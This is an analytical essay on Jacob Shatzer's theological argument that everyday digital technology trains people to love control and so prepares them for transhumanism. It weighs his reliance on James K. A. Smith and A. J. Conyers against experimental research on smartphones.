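# Jacob Shatzer on how everyday technology prepares people for transhumanism

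## Shatzer's claim and what he means by transhumanism

Jacob Shatzer, an American theologian, argues that ordinary digital technology makes its users more willing to accept transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to take human beings beyond their present limits. He thinks phones, social media profiles and virtual worlds teach people to want things that may make larger changes, such as copying their minds into a computer, seem less strange when somebody offers them. Few smartphone users want that now, and Shatzer does not suppose that they do.

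Shatzer is Provost and Vice President for Academic Affairs and Professor of Theological Studies at Union University in Jackson, Tennessee (Union University, *Jacob Shatzer*). He joined the faculty in 2017 and became provost in July 2024 (Ellsworth 2024, *Shatzer named Union University provost*). His doctorate, from Marquette University, emphasized theological ethics. His main book is *Transhumanism and the Image of God* (IVP Academic, 2019). The publisher's page for it describes him as an ordained Southern Baptist minister and the editor of a volume of essays by A. J. Conyers, a theologian whose criticism of the modern wish for control supplies part of Shatzer's argument.

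Shatzer developed the argument over most of a decade. Union University lists a 2011 conference talk and a 2012 article on whether people are forming themselves for a posthuman future. *A Posthuman Liturgy?* (2013), an article in *The New Bioethics*, treats human beings as lovers, uses the word "liturgy" for the practices that shape them, and considers virtual reality and robots in health care. In January 2019 Shatzer gave a short popular version in *New Year, New You?*, an essay for the evangelical website The Gospel Coalition. His main statement of the argument, *Transhumanism and the Image of God* (2019), followed that April and reuses parts of the 2013 article in its first chapter. *Fake and Future "Humans"* (2021) applies the same concern to artificial intelligence.

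Shatzer's theory is older than its standard example, the smartphone. The abstract of the 2013 article names virtual reality and robots, whereas by 2021 he was calling smartphones "the low-hanging fruit" in the Christian Scholar's Review interview *Transhumanism and the Image of God*. He already had a view of how practices shape people and later found that phones fit it, rather than arriving at the view by studying phone users.

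### Transhumanism, posthumanism and enhancement

"Transhumanism is the process, posthumanism the goal," Shatzer writes in the book. He uses posthumanism to mean the belief that there is a next stage in human evolution and that people will reach it through their connection to technology. Transhumanism promotes the values that lead to that stage and provides the "thinking and method" for reaching it. The Gospel Coalition essay makes nearly the same distinction, between commitment to a process and a vision of a future.

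The book also reduces transhumanism to two features: optimism that technology can radically alter human nature, and belief that each individual has a fundamental right to use technology for that purpose. Gossett (2020), a review also titled *Transhumanism and the Image of God*, quotes the sentence in full. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, someone may think mind uploading (the transfer or copying of a mind to a computer) is impossible and still believe that people may do whatever they like with their own bodies. The belief in a right matters more to Shatzer's case, since it is easier to see how daily habits could encourage a sense of entitlement to remake oneself than how they could encourage a prediction about neuroscience.

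Whether individual choice is central to transhumanism is partly a matter of interpretation. The Transhumanist Declaration, a short statement of the movement's principles, also calls for solidarity with people around the world and responsibility toward future generations. Shatzer quotes those passages, Gossett notes, but treats the Declaration's closing support for wide personal choice as decisive. In a critical review for Reading Religion, *Transhumanism and the Image of God* (2020), Joseph Kimmel objects that transhumanism is "broad and nebulous" and that Shatzer sets it too sharply against Christianity. Kimmel has a point about the sharpness, though Shatzer knows the movement is varied. *Introduction: From San Junipero to Eternity?*, an article in *Zygon*, cites Shatzer's book among its sources for the statement that transhumanism has no single agenda. In the 2021 interview, Shatzer grants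 that the wish to overcome suffering fits well with Christian hope, but adds that he thinks the movement tends toward a worldview with no room for a personal God.

His vocabulary matches that of at least one of the movement's philosophers. In *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, Sorgner writes that a key premise of transhumanism is that becoming posthuman is desirable, and he describes the transhuman as an intermediate form between the human and the posthuman. Readers from the humanities may know "posthumanism" in another sense. *Slouching toward New Humanism*, citing the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, explains that the word can also mean a search for alternatives to anthropocentrism, the habit of putting human beings at the centre of thought. Shatzer's criticisms do not address that project.

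Shatzer distinguishes therapy from enhancement. Without this distinction his thesis would be trivial, because anyone with a filled tooth would already be a transhumanist and there would be nothing left to prepare people for. Therapy restores a normal human capacity, as eyeglasses do in his example, while enhancement adds to or changes what lies within the normal human range. Replacement eyes that capture infrared and ultraviolet light, an example from Gossett, would be an enhancement because they would give their owner a sense that no human has.

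Shatzer acknowledges that some transhumanists reject the distinction because they deny that any human range is "normative". The distinction is also hard to apply in practice. An essay in The New Atlantis points out that the nanotechnology that might repair a damaged eye could just as readily sharpen a healthy one, and might then add abilities that nobody had before. The distinction therefore applies to uses and results, and a single device can fall on both sides of it. It still helps with one of Kimmel's examples, the medical implant that reduces a patient's suffering. Kimmel offers this as a part of transhumanism that Christians could welcome, but on Shatzer's definition an implant that restores lost function is therapy, which he does not object to.

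### Tools and their "governing logic"

Shatzer's whole argument rests on the view that tools come with a "governing logic", an idea he takes from the theologian Michael Hanby. People build a tool for a purpose, and that purpose stays in the tool. As Shatzer puts it, created things have "projects instilled in them by their creator". Users go along with the purpose, often without noticing, and in time it affects what they expect and value. In the interview, Shatzer gives the example of the phone camera. He recalls that people used to enjoy an experience without any pull to photograph and post it, and says many now live through events partly from the outside, thinking about how to display them. Most people assume instead that a tool is neutral and that its effects depend on how its owner uses it. Gossett, who teaches computer science, reports that a majority of his students disagree with Shatzer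 when they first meet the idea.

He places this view in media ecology, the field that studies how technologies work within cultures and change them over time, and he draws on several earlier critics. He borrows an image of the sea from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, by way of the theologian Craig Gay, to argue that a moral account of technology has to reach the waves on the surface, the currents beneath them and the depths below. He takes four "layers" of technology from John Dyer, another theologian: hardware, manufacturing, methodology and social usage. The last two explain how a device that is harmless as an object can still change a way of life. The best-known claim that digital tools change the minds of their users comes from Nicholas Carr, the journalist who asked in 2008 whether Google was making people stupid.

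Carr complains about lost concentration. According to Andy Crouch's joint review of the two theologians' books for Christianity Today (2019), Gay argues that technology has begun to bring diminishing returns for "ordinary embodied human beings". Crouch thinks Shatzer's most helpful contribution is showing that present habits train people to accept the next enhancement. Gay's and Shatzer's diagnoses are in some tension. If people increasingly feel that their devices leave them worse off, some may become warier of going further, so Shatzer needs a reason to think that the training outweighs the disappointment.

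Shatzer makes a stronger and a milder version of his claim about technology's neutrality. In the book, the values seem to sit inside the technology, which is "sneaking its values into us at almost every turn", in a phrase from the introduction reprinted in BibleMesh's *Transhumanism and the Image of God*. In the 2021 article, he argues more cautiously that even if technology "on its own" were neutral, people always encounter devices inside a culture that already has values. This milder view also appears in places in the book, where Shatzer approvingly quotes the writer Ron Srigley. Srigley finds nothing wrong with technology per se and instead blames "technological people", who have given up human ends for technical ones.

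Patheos' *Human Futures* compares Shatzer to Ellul and complains that he treats technology as a "demonic-like agency" while the people who make it stay hidden. This is a fair objection to his strong phrase about sneaking, but it goes too far as a criticism of the book. In the first chapter, Shatzer says plainly that companies design products to form habits because habits make money. He also describes a communitarian business that found email was causing misunderstandings, as people talked less face to face, and that came to judge its tools by whether they helped people work well together.

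Shatzer's argument requires only the milder view, since it is enough that devices, as firms now design them and people now use them, train certain wants. But if makers and communities put the values in technology, they could put others there instead. The claim that modern technology "tends toward a transhuman future" would then describe only present products and customs, which could change.

### The argument in five steps

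Shatzer does not number his premises. The following is a reconstruction, drawn mostly from the first chapter of the book.

1. *What people love moves them more than what they think.* Shatzer adopts from the philosopher James K. A. Smith the view that human beings are "primarily lovers, not merely thinkers".

2. *Repeated practices train love.* "Loving rightly requires practice," Shatzer writes, and much of that practice consists of mundane acts that nobody expects to matter. Smith's word for practices that teach people what to want most is "liturgies", whether or not they have anything to do with religion.

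3. *Digital devices are unusually strong practices of this kind.* All tools form their users to some degree, Shatzer concedes, but he thinks digital technology is "a very different game". People have access to it at every hour, it is unusually habit-forming, and it encourages them to look for a technical solution to every problem.

4. *Devices reward control and self-design.* A user picks the body of an avatar and decides which parts of a life to show on social media. Such use can teach people "to love power and control in inappropriate ways", and Shatzer, drawing here on Conyers, calls the result a "liturgy of control".

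5. *Transhumanism extends the same values, so ordinary use makes it easier to accept.* Someone who has grown used to designing a self on a screen has less reason to balk at designing one in the flesh. Virtual worlds, Shatzer says, make people "more open to the values of transhumanism".

Shatzer concludes that everyday technology gradually makes people ready for transhumanism. He allows that some people will come to accept it through research and reflection, but he is interested in the others, who "will gradually change in less dramatic senses" because of the tools they use. The Gospel Coalition essay says that Christians who absorb the story of self-construction do so slowly and unintentionally. Shatzer told the broadcaster Faith Radio that small decisions on "seemingly less significant things" make people more likely to want a part in the transhumanist story later. Nobody has to plan this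 process, and a sympathetic review, Think Theology's *Are You Becoming a Transhumanist?*, stresses that Shatzer is not offering a "wacky conspiracy theory" about Silicon Valley.

Shatzer's wording is often cautious. He writes that "uncritical use" of technology "can shape us to be more attracted to transhumanism", and he recommends engaging technology "creatively and critically" rather than giving it up. He closes the first chapter by asking whether technology is shaping people to pursue transhumanism, "Or at least be more interested in doing so?" These outcomes are different, because a person might become curious about brain implants, or stop finding them repellent, and still decline one. Evidence of growing interest would support the weaker claim, but would not show that technology leads people to pursue transhumanism.

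The premises also differ in kind. That love governs people more than thought does is a philosophical and theological thesis, and a reader may accept it while doubting everything Shatzer says about phones. The claim that phones form habits more powerfully than older tools did is empirical and needs to be tested by measurement. The claim about control is an interpretation of what people are doing when they use their devices. Kimmel's review challenges this claim most strongly, arguing that smartphones do not necessarily communicate a "transhuman agenda". Shatzer can reply that his argument requires only a habit, not an agenda, but he still has to show that the habit is one of control. People also use phones to answer their mothers, and it is far from obvious that this forms a habit of control.

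The weakest step in Shatzer's argument is the one from loving control to accepting transhumanism. It depends on an attitude learned in one setting carrying over to another where the stakes are much higher, so that people comfortable with editing a profile become comfortable with editing a body. That may happen, but it doesn't follow from the two activities expressing similar values, because both could have an older common source. Shatzer suggests a possible source in his Gospel Coalition essay, where he writes that the supposed right of self-creation is "fundamentally a product of Enlightenment individualism" and that digital technology has given people many more opportunities to indulge it. On that account, devices strengthen an existing desire, and an individualist culture might have warmed to transhumanism without them.

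## How repeated practices train people to want control

In the second half of his first chapter, Shatzer combines two theories to show how habits can lead people to love control. Smith explains how repeating an act can change what a person wants. Conyers thinks modern people have come to want mastery.

### Smith on love and habit

Smith developed his view in the Cultural Liturgies trilogy (2009–2017), which Shatzer condenses to four claims. First, people are "intentional" creatures, which in philosophy means that their minds are always about something, and their most basic way of relating to the world is to love or desire it. Second, that love always aims at some version of the good life, often without their knowing it. Third, habits and dispositions prime people to act in certain ways. Fourth, bodily routines and rituals shape the imagination and so teach people what to love and worship.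 By imagination, Smith means the way a person takes the world to be before thinking about it.

The Calvin Institute of Christian Worship quotes Smith as writing that "our ultimate love is what we worship." If he is right, people's opinions are a poor guide to what they love. For example, someone can disapprove of greed and still feel after a bad week that a new coat would help.

Smith distinguishes thin habits from thick ones. Thin habits, such as flossing, seem not to affect what a person loves, while thick habits are full of meaning and help to make people who they are. He regards no habit as neutral, because even a thin one can serve a thick end. Shatzer's example is exercise. Two people's workouts may look the same to an observer, though one person hopes for many more years with the family and the other wants to become attractive enough to leave a spouse and start again with someone else.

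Smith defines liturgies as "ritual practices that function as pedagogies of ultimate desire", and his first example is the shopping mall. Shoppers walk past advertisements full of contented people, buy something, enjoy it for a while and come back. Shatzer says they come to feel that consumption will solve their problems, even if they believe otherwise and nobody at the mall has argued for it. Through the routine they absorb a view of what is wrong with life (they lack something), what a good life looks like and how to get there. Smith finds similar views in patriotic displays at sporting events and in much of university life.

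The mall fits the theory unusually well because it exists to sell things and its advertisements depict the good life. But people also go there because they already want to buy something, so the example does not show whether the routine created the desire.

Smith himself applied the theory to phones. Piippo (2011), in *An iPhoned Worldview*, quotes a blog post in which Smith says that handling an iPhone trains its owner to treat the world as available, "to be selected, scaled, scanned, tapped, and enjoyed". Smith used nearly the same words two years later in the second volume of the trilogy. He had therefore already connected small gestures to a sense of mastery. Shatzer adds that this sense may lead to transhumanism, and he takes from Conyers a reason to worry about mastery.

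### Conyers on being called

Shatzer acknowledges that Conyers's book *The Listening Heart* (2006) does not discuss technology. The applications to phones and virtual worlds are Shatzer's own.

The book is about vocation. The word now usually means a career, but Conyers (2004), in *The Meaning of Vocation*, rejects both that sense and the monastic one. His model is Lazarus, the dead man whom Jesus calls out of a tomb. Conyers writes that human beings do not merely exist but are "called forth" to a divine purpose.

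Shatzer draws four points from Conyers. First, a call implies a caller, so freedom lies in being able to answer, not in acting on one's own impulse. Second, the call is often to something the hearer does not want. A study guide to Conyers's article from the Center for Christian Ethics at Baylor University (2004) contrasts this with the modern advice to "think for ourselves". Third, obedience nearly always brings hardship, as it did for Jeremiah and Paul, whose own communities threatened them with death. Fourth, distraction is a greater danger than a wrong choice for someone who has heard a call.

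The fitting response to a call is attention, which for Conyers means giving up a self-centred view of life and turning toward what matters most. He thinks prayer consists in doing this. Distracted people order their lives around something related but less important. In his example, a furniture maker has to earn money, but one who cares mainly about profit has become distracted from making good furniture, however hard he concentrates on his accounts. By the same standard, someone who spends an hour absorbed in improving an online profile may be distracted the whole time. Carr's complaint about lost concentration is different, because better concentration would solve the problem he describes.

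When people no longer expect a call, Conyers argues, they look for harmony through control. They seek knowledge to master things rather than to take their place among them. Relationships suffer because only one party's will is expressed and conversation stops. According to Baylor University's *General Studies Related to Vocation*, the book blames the modern loss of vocation for personal alienation, social fragmentation and widespread violence, which is a lot to attribute to one cause. Conyers places that loss in modernity at large, and Shatzer goes back further, describing the desire for control as "a new and more accessible form of common human temptations".

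Shatzer cannot object to all control, because the same chapter cites the opening of Genesis, where God tells human beings to fill, subdue and rule the earth. His complaint is about loving control "in inappropriate ways". He thinks people rule rightly when they do it as God's representatives and for more than their own gain. A reader who does not believe that God calls people to tasks can still accept part of this view, because people also have duties they did not choose, such as caring for a sick parent. On either view, whether control is objectionable depends on the purpose of the act, which is hard to tell from a gesture on a screen.

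### The liturgy of control

Shatzer's phrase "liturgy of control" combines the two accounts. He takes from Smith the idea that small bodily acts train desire, and from Conyers the desire for control, which he suspects these acts train. A phone's owner taps the screen and gets a song, a taxi or a stranger's opinion. After thousands of repetitions, the owner may expect the rest of life to respond as readily.

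The Convivial Society, L. M. Sacasas's newsletter about technology and culture, gives an example of how such an expectation could spread. Sacasas writes that people turn to their tools largely for speed and efficiency, so they should not be surprised if they become unable to bear delay. Shatzer connects this to transhumanism through a remark by the ethicist Michael Hauskeller that "enhancement basically means more control" over what people feel, what they remember and when they die.

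However, phone users often have little control. Shatzer quotes the journalist Tony Reinke, who says that people flicking through their feeds feel in charge but are the "puppets" of a lucrative industry. A review of Samuel James's *Digital Liturgies* at Religion & Liberty Online similarly says that users cede power to the companies that own the technology. Shatzer answers that people love the feeling of control even when it is an illusion. His answer is coherent, and advertisers have long relied on something like it. But people who discover that their feed has been steering them may trust the next device less.

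### A photograph of dinner

Shatzer's example of the phone camera is one way to test the scheme. Suppose that most weeks a father photographs Sunday dinner before anyone eats. He moves the good dish to the front, asks the children to look up, picks the best of six shots, crops out the laundry and posts the result. During the meal he checks his phone twice to see who has responded.

The father gets responses to the picture but none to a good conversation that nobody recorded. Over time he may come to feel that a good family life is one he can arrange and that looks good to other people. A review of Shatzer on the website Ethics and Culture describes the general pattern as a focus on "documentable events rather than companionable experiences". In Conyers's terms, the father is distracted, because the picture is related to the meal but matters less than the people eating it. In Smith's terms,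 a thin habit has begun to serve a thick end.

It is less clear that the goal is control. According to Englewood Review of Books' *James K.A. Smith*, in 2013 Smith called social media a "ubiquitous panopticon", after the prison design in which guards can watch any inmate at any time. He said that it fosters vainglory, which is a different vice from wanting control. The father controls the picture but not what his friends think of it, and if he keeps checking for their approval, he becomes dependent on them.

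The theologian Michael Burdett also interprets this gesture in *Incarnation, Posthumanism and Performative Anthropology* (2021), where he compares photographs of St Peter's Square from 2005 and 2013. Only the later one shows thousands of lit screens, as people take pictures of the new pope. Burdett concludes that the faithful preferred to live the experience through their phones, which he takes as a sign that they value information above material reality. The photographs show only that by 2013 many people owned a camera phone and held it up at the big moment, which is not enough to support his conclusion. Burdett also says that his nieces and nephews would know him less well without video calls, so he does not think a screen always comes between people.

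The control reading of the dinner would be weaker if the father posted the picture only to relatives, for a grandmother who could not travel, and would have been just as happy to send her a blurred one. It would also be weaker if he forgot about the picture once the food was served. If the reading is right, years of posting should leave him less patient with meals he cannot arrange. If he minds spilled gravy no more than his brother, who never posts anything, the habit has probably not trained him to love control. Jeff Bilbro, reviewing Smith for Mere Orthodoxy, writes that when people's motives make the difference and their actions look the same, it can be difficult to discern which "kingdom" a practice serves.

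### Whether practice forms love or follows it

Perhaps the father posts pictures because he always cared how his family looked to others. In that case the habit expresses a love that it did not create. The cyberpsychologist Mary Aiken, whom Shatzer himself quotes, lends this some support. She writes that technology can amplify or escalate a behaviour when it meets "an underlying predisposition", which implies that the predisposition was already there. Bilbro also expects people's loves to govern their practices, since he thinks that Christians whose worship has formed them will no longer want to join in some of the most corrosive secular liturgies.

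Smith can accept that desires and practices shape each other, and his theory is more believable if he does. A mild interest may lead someone to take up a practice, which then strengthens the interest. He cannot accept that practices merely follow desires, and Sacasas's experience supports him. Sacasas notices that he has opened Twitter the moment a sentence gets stuck, even though he wants to keep writing. He concludes, "By what we unthinkingly do, we undermine what we say we want."

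Still, this shows only that repetition trained a reflex. Sacasas evidently loved writing enough to be annoyed by it. Smith's and Shatzer's arguments both require that the habit change what a person cares about most, and examples of unwanted reflexes do not establish that. To test for such a change, a researcher would have to ask people what they want before they take up a practice, ask again some years later, and compare them with similar people who never took it up.

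### Why regular worshippers also absorb consumer habits

If repeated ritual shapes what people love, those who have worshipped every week since childhood should have different desires from their neighbours, but Smith admits that many do not. He calls this the "Godfather problem", after the scene in *The Godfather* in which Michael Corleone takes part in a baptism while his men commit murders he has ordered. Pryor Thoughts' *Blogging Jamie Smith Occasional Series 12* (2018) quotes Smith's concession that people can spend their whole lives in historic Christian worship and emerge "not only unformed but perhaps even malformed".

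In *We Need More Than Liturgy* (Christianity Today, 2014), Kirsten Guidero, then a doctoral candidate in theology, described a real case. More than a thousand students at a Christian university took part enthusiastically in a carefully planned communion service. Many then went to parties that ended, for some, in alcohol poisoning or sexual assault. Their worship had engaged their bodies and emotions, as Smith recommends, yet "they just lived two different lives". Guidero describes only one campus and does not compare these students with those who skipped the service, but her example does show that reverent participation is not enough.

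Guidero also questions Smith's evidence for the priority of the body. Smith tells of a woman with amnesia who forgot an interviewer between meetings. After the interviewer pricked her with a pin hidden in his hand, she refused to shake hands with him, though she still did not recognize him. Smith takes this to show that the body can learn what the mind does not. Guidero replies that the woman's brain damage makes her a poor model for everyone else, and that her case shows how closely body and brain normally work together. She wants worshippers to also reflect on their motives and gather facts. Otherwise, she argues, rival emotional appeals will pull them back and forth.

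Smith has partly conceded this point. In the interview *You Can't Think Your Way to God*, Christianity Today asked him why ritual works for Alcoholics Anonymous when so many churchgoers do not seem to live their faith. He answered that reflection should accompany spiritual practices. In *Going Through the Motions*, Smith (2014) says people raised in a tradition often never learn why they worship as they do, and so never make the tradition their own. He sees some virtue in going through the motions, and hopes his children, who mostly slept through worship at fifteen, will understand it at twenty-seven.

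Smith also replies that the failures confirm his theory. According to the theologian Anthony Scordino in *Liturgical Animals in a Secular Age* (2023), Smith holds that worshippers become consumers because they take part in consumer rituals more often and more earnestly than in Christian ones. Burdett calls this mixture "performative syncretism", in which people unknowingly take part in practices that serve several ideologies at once. The theologian David Fitch, in *Fitch Reviews JKA Smith*, had doubted that an hour and a half on Sunday could prepare anyone for the rest of the week. In Smith's account, that limited time helps explain why worshippers become consumers.

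The explanation is plausible but too easy, because its defenders can credit liturgy when worshippers become generous and blame another liturgy when they become acquisitive. The theory can predict something only if they say in advance which practices are stronger. Time spent can't be the only measure of strength, though it would heavily favour phones over church, because people sleep for a third of their lives without coming to worship sleep. Smith also says that worship is not "ultimately or only" about effectiveness, because Christians owe it to God whatever it does to them. That may be a good reason to go to church, but it doesn't support Shatzer's claim about phones, which is entirely about effects.

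Scordino finds a deeper inconsistency between Smith's remedies and his theory. The remedies are mostly intellectual, and include teaching people what worship means, exposing secular rituals for what they are, and approaching services more deliberately. But Smith's theory gives the intellect a small part, and he cites research that only about 5 percent of daily activity comes from conscious choice. Scordino infers that those few conscious moments may be the most formative. He also notes that Smith thinks Christian rituals lose their power when worshippers do not understand them, but that secular rituals work because people do not see what they are doing.

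Shatzer warns about "uncritical use". If reflection can weaken a ritual's hold, critical users have a real defence and his advice to them makes sense. But the more effective reflection is, the less reason there is to believe his starting premise, that love moves people so much more than thought does.

### Technology and its makers

If human beings design these habits, Shatzer's argument should account for them. A critic on the Patheos blog Digital Wisdom accuses him of hiding them and prefers the approach of Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger. Their book *Re-Engineering Humanity* also warns that technology can make people passive, but they hold human beings wholly responsible for what they build and how they respond to it. With Shatzer, the critic says, "our only option seems to be resistance".

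Shatzer partly answers this when he discusses companies that profit from habits. He draws on Nir Eyal, the author of *Hooked: How to Build Habit-Forming Products*, who says a "trinity" of access, data and speed gives firms unprecedented opportunities to form habits. Shatzer also ends his first chapter with something users can do, quoting the writer Michael Harris: "First notice the difference. And then, every time, choose."

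Just before Harris, though, Shatzer quotes John Rhodes, from the communitarian business that grew wary of email. Rhodes says that a technology's structure shapes its outcome more than its users' intent does, and that "once introduced, it plays its hand". This is very close to the view the critic attributes to Shatzer, and Shatzer does not reconcile it with Harris's advice. He could do so by saying that designers determine the structure, and after that a single user's intentions matter little. Sacasas says something similar when he warns that people who ignore their technological liturgies cede power to the interests of those who designed them.

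But if designers have most of the power, advice to users is not enough. *Reclaiming Attention*, by Hiniker and Wobbrock of the University of Washington, starts from a Christian concern with attention much like Conyers's and applies it to the design of technology. It argues that products built to hold people's attention for advertisers undermine their relationships. Shatzer does not hide the makers' role, but his chapter asks nothing of engineers or companies, and he sometimes writes as if the device were the one acting.

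Harris's advice also depends on a point Smith conceded to his critics, that deliberate thought can interrupt a habit. If it could not, users would be unable to choose "every time." The more often they interrupt their habits, the less their daily gestures will determine what they come to love.

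## Whether smartphones shape people more than older tools

Shatzer argues that digital technology shapes its users more than a hammer does because people always have access to it, it forms habits more powerfully than other tools do, and it is very effective at making "technological people", who put technical ends before human ones.

### Access, habit and "technological people"

People take their phones home with them, whereas a carpenter can leave a hammer in the workshop. Shatzer gives the example of bullying: children could once get away from bullies by going home, but now they receive the bullies' messages there too. To show how quickly phone use grew, he cites Adam Alter's book *Irresistible* (2017), which reports that adults spent an average of 18 minutes a day on their phones in 2008 and 2 hours 48 minutes in 2015. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*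 (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 4.6 hours a day for the average American smartphone user. Alter's figures seem to cover all adults, so part of the later rise may come from leaving out people who don't own a smartphone.

Carr (2017), in *How Smartphones Hijack Our Minds*, cites Apple's data that a typical iPhone owner uses the phone some 80 times a day, or nearly 30,000 times a year. This repetition matters if Smith is right about habit, but a working carpenter probably swings a hammer more often. A better contrast is that the carpenter swings the hammer only to drive nails, while the phone's owner uses one device to reach friends, follow the news, get directions, play music and pass the time in a queue.

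Shatzer claims that the addictive power of digital technology is "on a different scale" from that of other technologies, and even of many addictive substances, but his support for this is thin. He quotes technologists and journalists, mentions rehabilitation centres for internet addiction, and leaves open whether users are addicted to the beautiful device, to information, or, as the writer Alan Jacobs argues, to other people. If Jacobs is right, some of the phone's pull comes from a love of other people, which Shatzer wants to encourage. When he compares phones with drugs and alcohol, he says only that people can give up drink, whereas many jobs require email. That makes phones hard to avoid, but it doesn't show that they are more addictive than alcohol.

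The claim about "technological people" has a similar problem. Shatzer's evidence is that people now try to solve technical problems by buying more technology. John Bombaro, reviewing Shatzer for Modern Reformation, puts the idea more sharply, saying that devices "make disciples of tech". But Shatzer treats this change in people as a result of the access and addiction he has already discussed, so it isn't separate evidence that phones are special.

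Some of Shatzer's other evidence would apply equally to older tools. He quotes the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who says that the brain "will adapt to whatever environment in which it is placed". If so, it would also adapt to a workshop. According to a review of Shatzer on the blog Bob on Books, he introduces his subject with the history of timekeeping. Clocks are a much stronger example than hammers of an older tool that shapes people. People eat, work and wake by the clock whether or not they are hungry or tired. A phone could easily shape its owner more than a hammer does and still change daily life less than clocks did.

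Shatzer admits that the evidence was incomplete when he wrote. He quotes Mary Aiken, who said in 2016 that anyone wanting hard evidence about children would have to wait ten or twenty years for long-term studies. He answers that "we do not have the luxury to simply wait and wonder." That is a fair reply from a parent who has to decide now, but it does not make his claim true. Ten years have now passed, and the main experiments relevant to his case lasted between ten minutes and a month.

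### The experiment with a phone in the room

Shatzer describes only one experiment in full in his first chapter. He says that in a British study of 142 people, half had a conversation with a smartphone in the room and half without one, and that empathy and trust were lower when the phone was present, although nobody used it. His source is Carr's newspaper essay. *Can you connect with me now?* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2012), which reports the original research, is weaker than either summary suggests.

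In one of two experiments, Przybylski and Weinstein had 74 people, paired with strangers, spend ten minutes discussing an interesting event from the past month. For some pairs, a phone that belonged to neither person lay on a nearby desk, outside their direct view. For the others, a pocket notebook lay there instead, so the experiment compares a phone with an older tool. Pairs with the phone felt less close and rated their new relationship lower.

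The other experiment had 68 people, or 34 pairs, and was the only one to measure trust and empathy. The researchers asked some pairs to discuss plastic holiday trees and others to discuss the most meaningful events of their past year. The phone made no difference when pairs discussed trees, but when they discussed meaningful events, people with the phone nearby trusted their partners less and felt less understood by them. The result Shatzer reports therefore comes from about half of the 34 pairs.

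Shatzer follows Carr in merging the two experiments into one. He also calls the device a smartphone, though later researchers describe it as a cellphone. The experimenters asked participants how well they thought their partners had understood them, so Shatzer's phrase "a loss of empathy" could wrongly suggest that people cared less about each other.

Carr adds that researchers at Virginia Tech "validated" the result. They observed 100 pairs talking in a coffee shop and, according to The Journalist's Resource, noted whether anyone used or touched a mobile device or put one on the table. The 29 pairs in which someone did reported less connection and empathy. But the researchers didn't assign who had a phone out, and Courtright and Caplan (2020), in *Two Meta-Analyses of Mobile Phone Use and Presence*, point out that a poor conversation may have led people to reach for their phones.

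Researchers who controlled where the phone was have mostly failed to find the effect. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Can you connect with me now?*, lists two attempts, both recorded as failures. In the larger one, *How bad is the mere presence of a phone?*, Linares and Sellier (2021) tested 356 people in 136 groups. They again had strangers talk for ten minutes with either a phone or a notebook present, and in two studies they found no effect on the quality of the relationship. But they questioned participants only after they had also done a creative task, by which time a small effect might have faded.

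Courtright and Caplan pooled six studies of phones that nobody was using, with 601 people in all, and found an average effect that was negative but not statistically significant. With only six studies, they had about an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, so they could not rule one out. One of the six was their own experiment, which did not reproduce the effect (Caplan and Courtright, *The Effects of Mobile Device Use and Presence*, 2023). An idle phone may still slightly harm a serious conversation between strangers, but Shatzer should not base any argument on that.

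Shatzer has much better support for a remark he makes in passing after describing the study, when he asks readers to imagine "how much worse it is" if one person is busy sending a message. Courtright and Caplan also pooled 37 studies of people who actually used a phone in company, with 7,515 participants, and found a clear negative effect on how others saw them and the conversation (average correlation about −0.35). In their own experiment, participants reacted badly when the researchers' assistant used a phone, whether or not something had prompted the assistant to do so.

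It is less certain that people object to the phone itself. *Feeling Ostracized by Others' Smartphone Use* describes an experiment that compared talking to someone who used a phone with talking to someone who stopped three times to drink water. Participants whose partner used a phone felt more ostracized and thought the partner less polite and attentive, but the two groups did not differ on the other measures, including trust. People also ignored one another while reading newspapers. Phones probably give them many more occasions to do so, which is again a difference in access.

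Both research teams suggest that the effect of an idle phone may have disappeared because people have got used to phones. Shatzer could welcome this explanation, since he expects people to stop noticing what technology does to them. But he originally cited the discomfort as evidence of harm, so he can't also count its disappearance as evidence unless he says beforehand which one his theory predicts. It is also quite possible that the effect never existed, since the first experiments were small.

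### Two weeks without mobile internet

A trial by Castelo and colleagues suits Shatzer's question better because it changed how people lived for weeks. They recruited 467 people who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks, though participants could still call, text, and go online on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned some people to start at once and others to wait two weeks as a comparison group.

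In the group that started at once, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Wellbeing, mental health and scores on a computer test of sustained attention all improved, while the waiting group did not change on any of the three. The waiting group improved by similar amounts when its turn came. The gain in attention was small, though Castelo and colleagues compare it to reversing ten years of age-related decline. The standardised gains in wellbeing and mental health were about twice as large.

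They also report that 91 percent of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but if three unrelated scores drifted up or down at random, about seven people in eight would do the same. The comparison with the waiting group is much better evidence. But everyone knew whether their internet was blocked, and people who expect a break from their phones to do them good may report feeling better. Expectation is less likely to explain the attention scores, which were not self-reported. About a third of participants did not complete all three rounds of surveys, and those who dropped out had started with worse mental health and attention.

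Most participants could not or did not keep to the plan. Of the 467, only 266 set up the app and only 119 kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. This may support Shatzer's claim about habit, but the trial does not distinguish people who turned the internet back on because they missed scrolling from people who needed a map. It does bear out the remark he quotes from Alter, "Abstinence isn't an option". The app worked fairly well for those who used it, though using an app to solve a problem with apps is the kind of remedy that Shatzer takes as a sign of "technological people".

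### Attention, wellbeing and what people love

Studies of phones measure several different things, and Shatzer's argument needs the one they leave out.

The evidence on attention is mixed. Carr reports an experiment on 520 students in which those with their phones in view did worst on tests of mental capacity, and those who had left their phones in another room did best. But when Hartanto, Lua and colleagues combined 33 studies of this kind in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, they found an average effect very close to zero. Another meta-analysis, discussed in Scientific American, found some effect on working memory, though not one that gives much cause for alarm. Together with the trial by Castelo and colleagues, these findings suggest that constant internet access weakens concentration more than a phone lying nearby does. None of this research concerns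 attention in Conyers's sense of care for what matters most.

The evidence on wellbeing is stronger, at least over a few weeks. But wellbeing is not Shatzer's main worry. He would still object to phones that made everyone cheerful if they also made people love control. A Christian who expects obedience to bring hardship can hardly judge how well a practice forms people by how happy it makes them.

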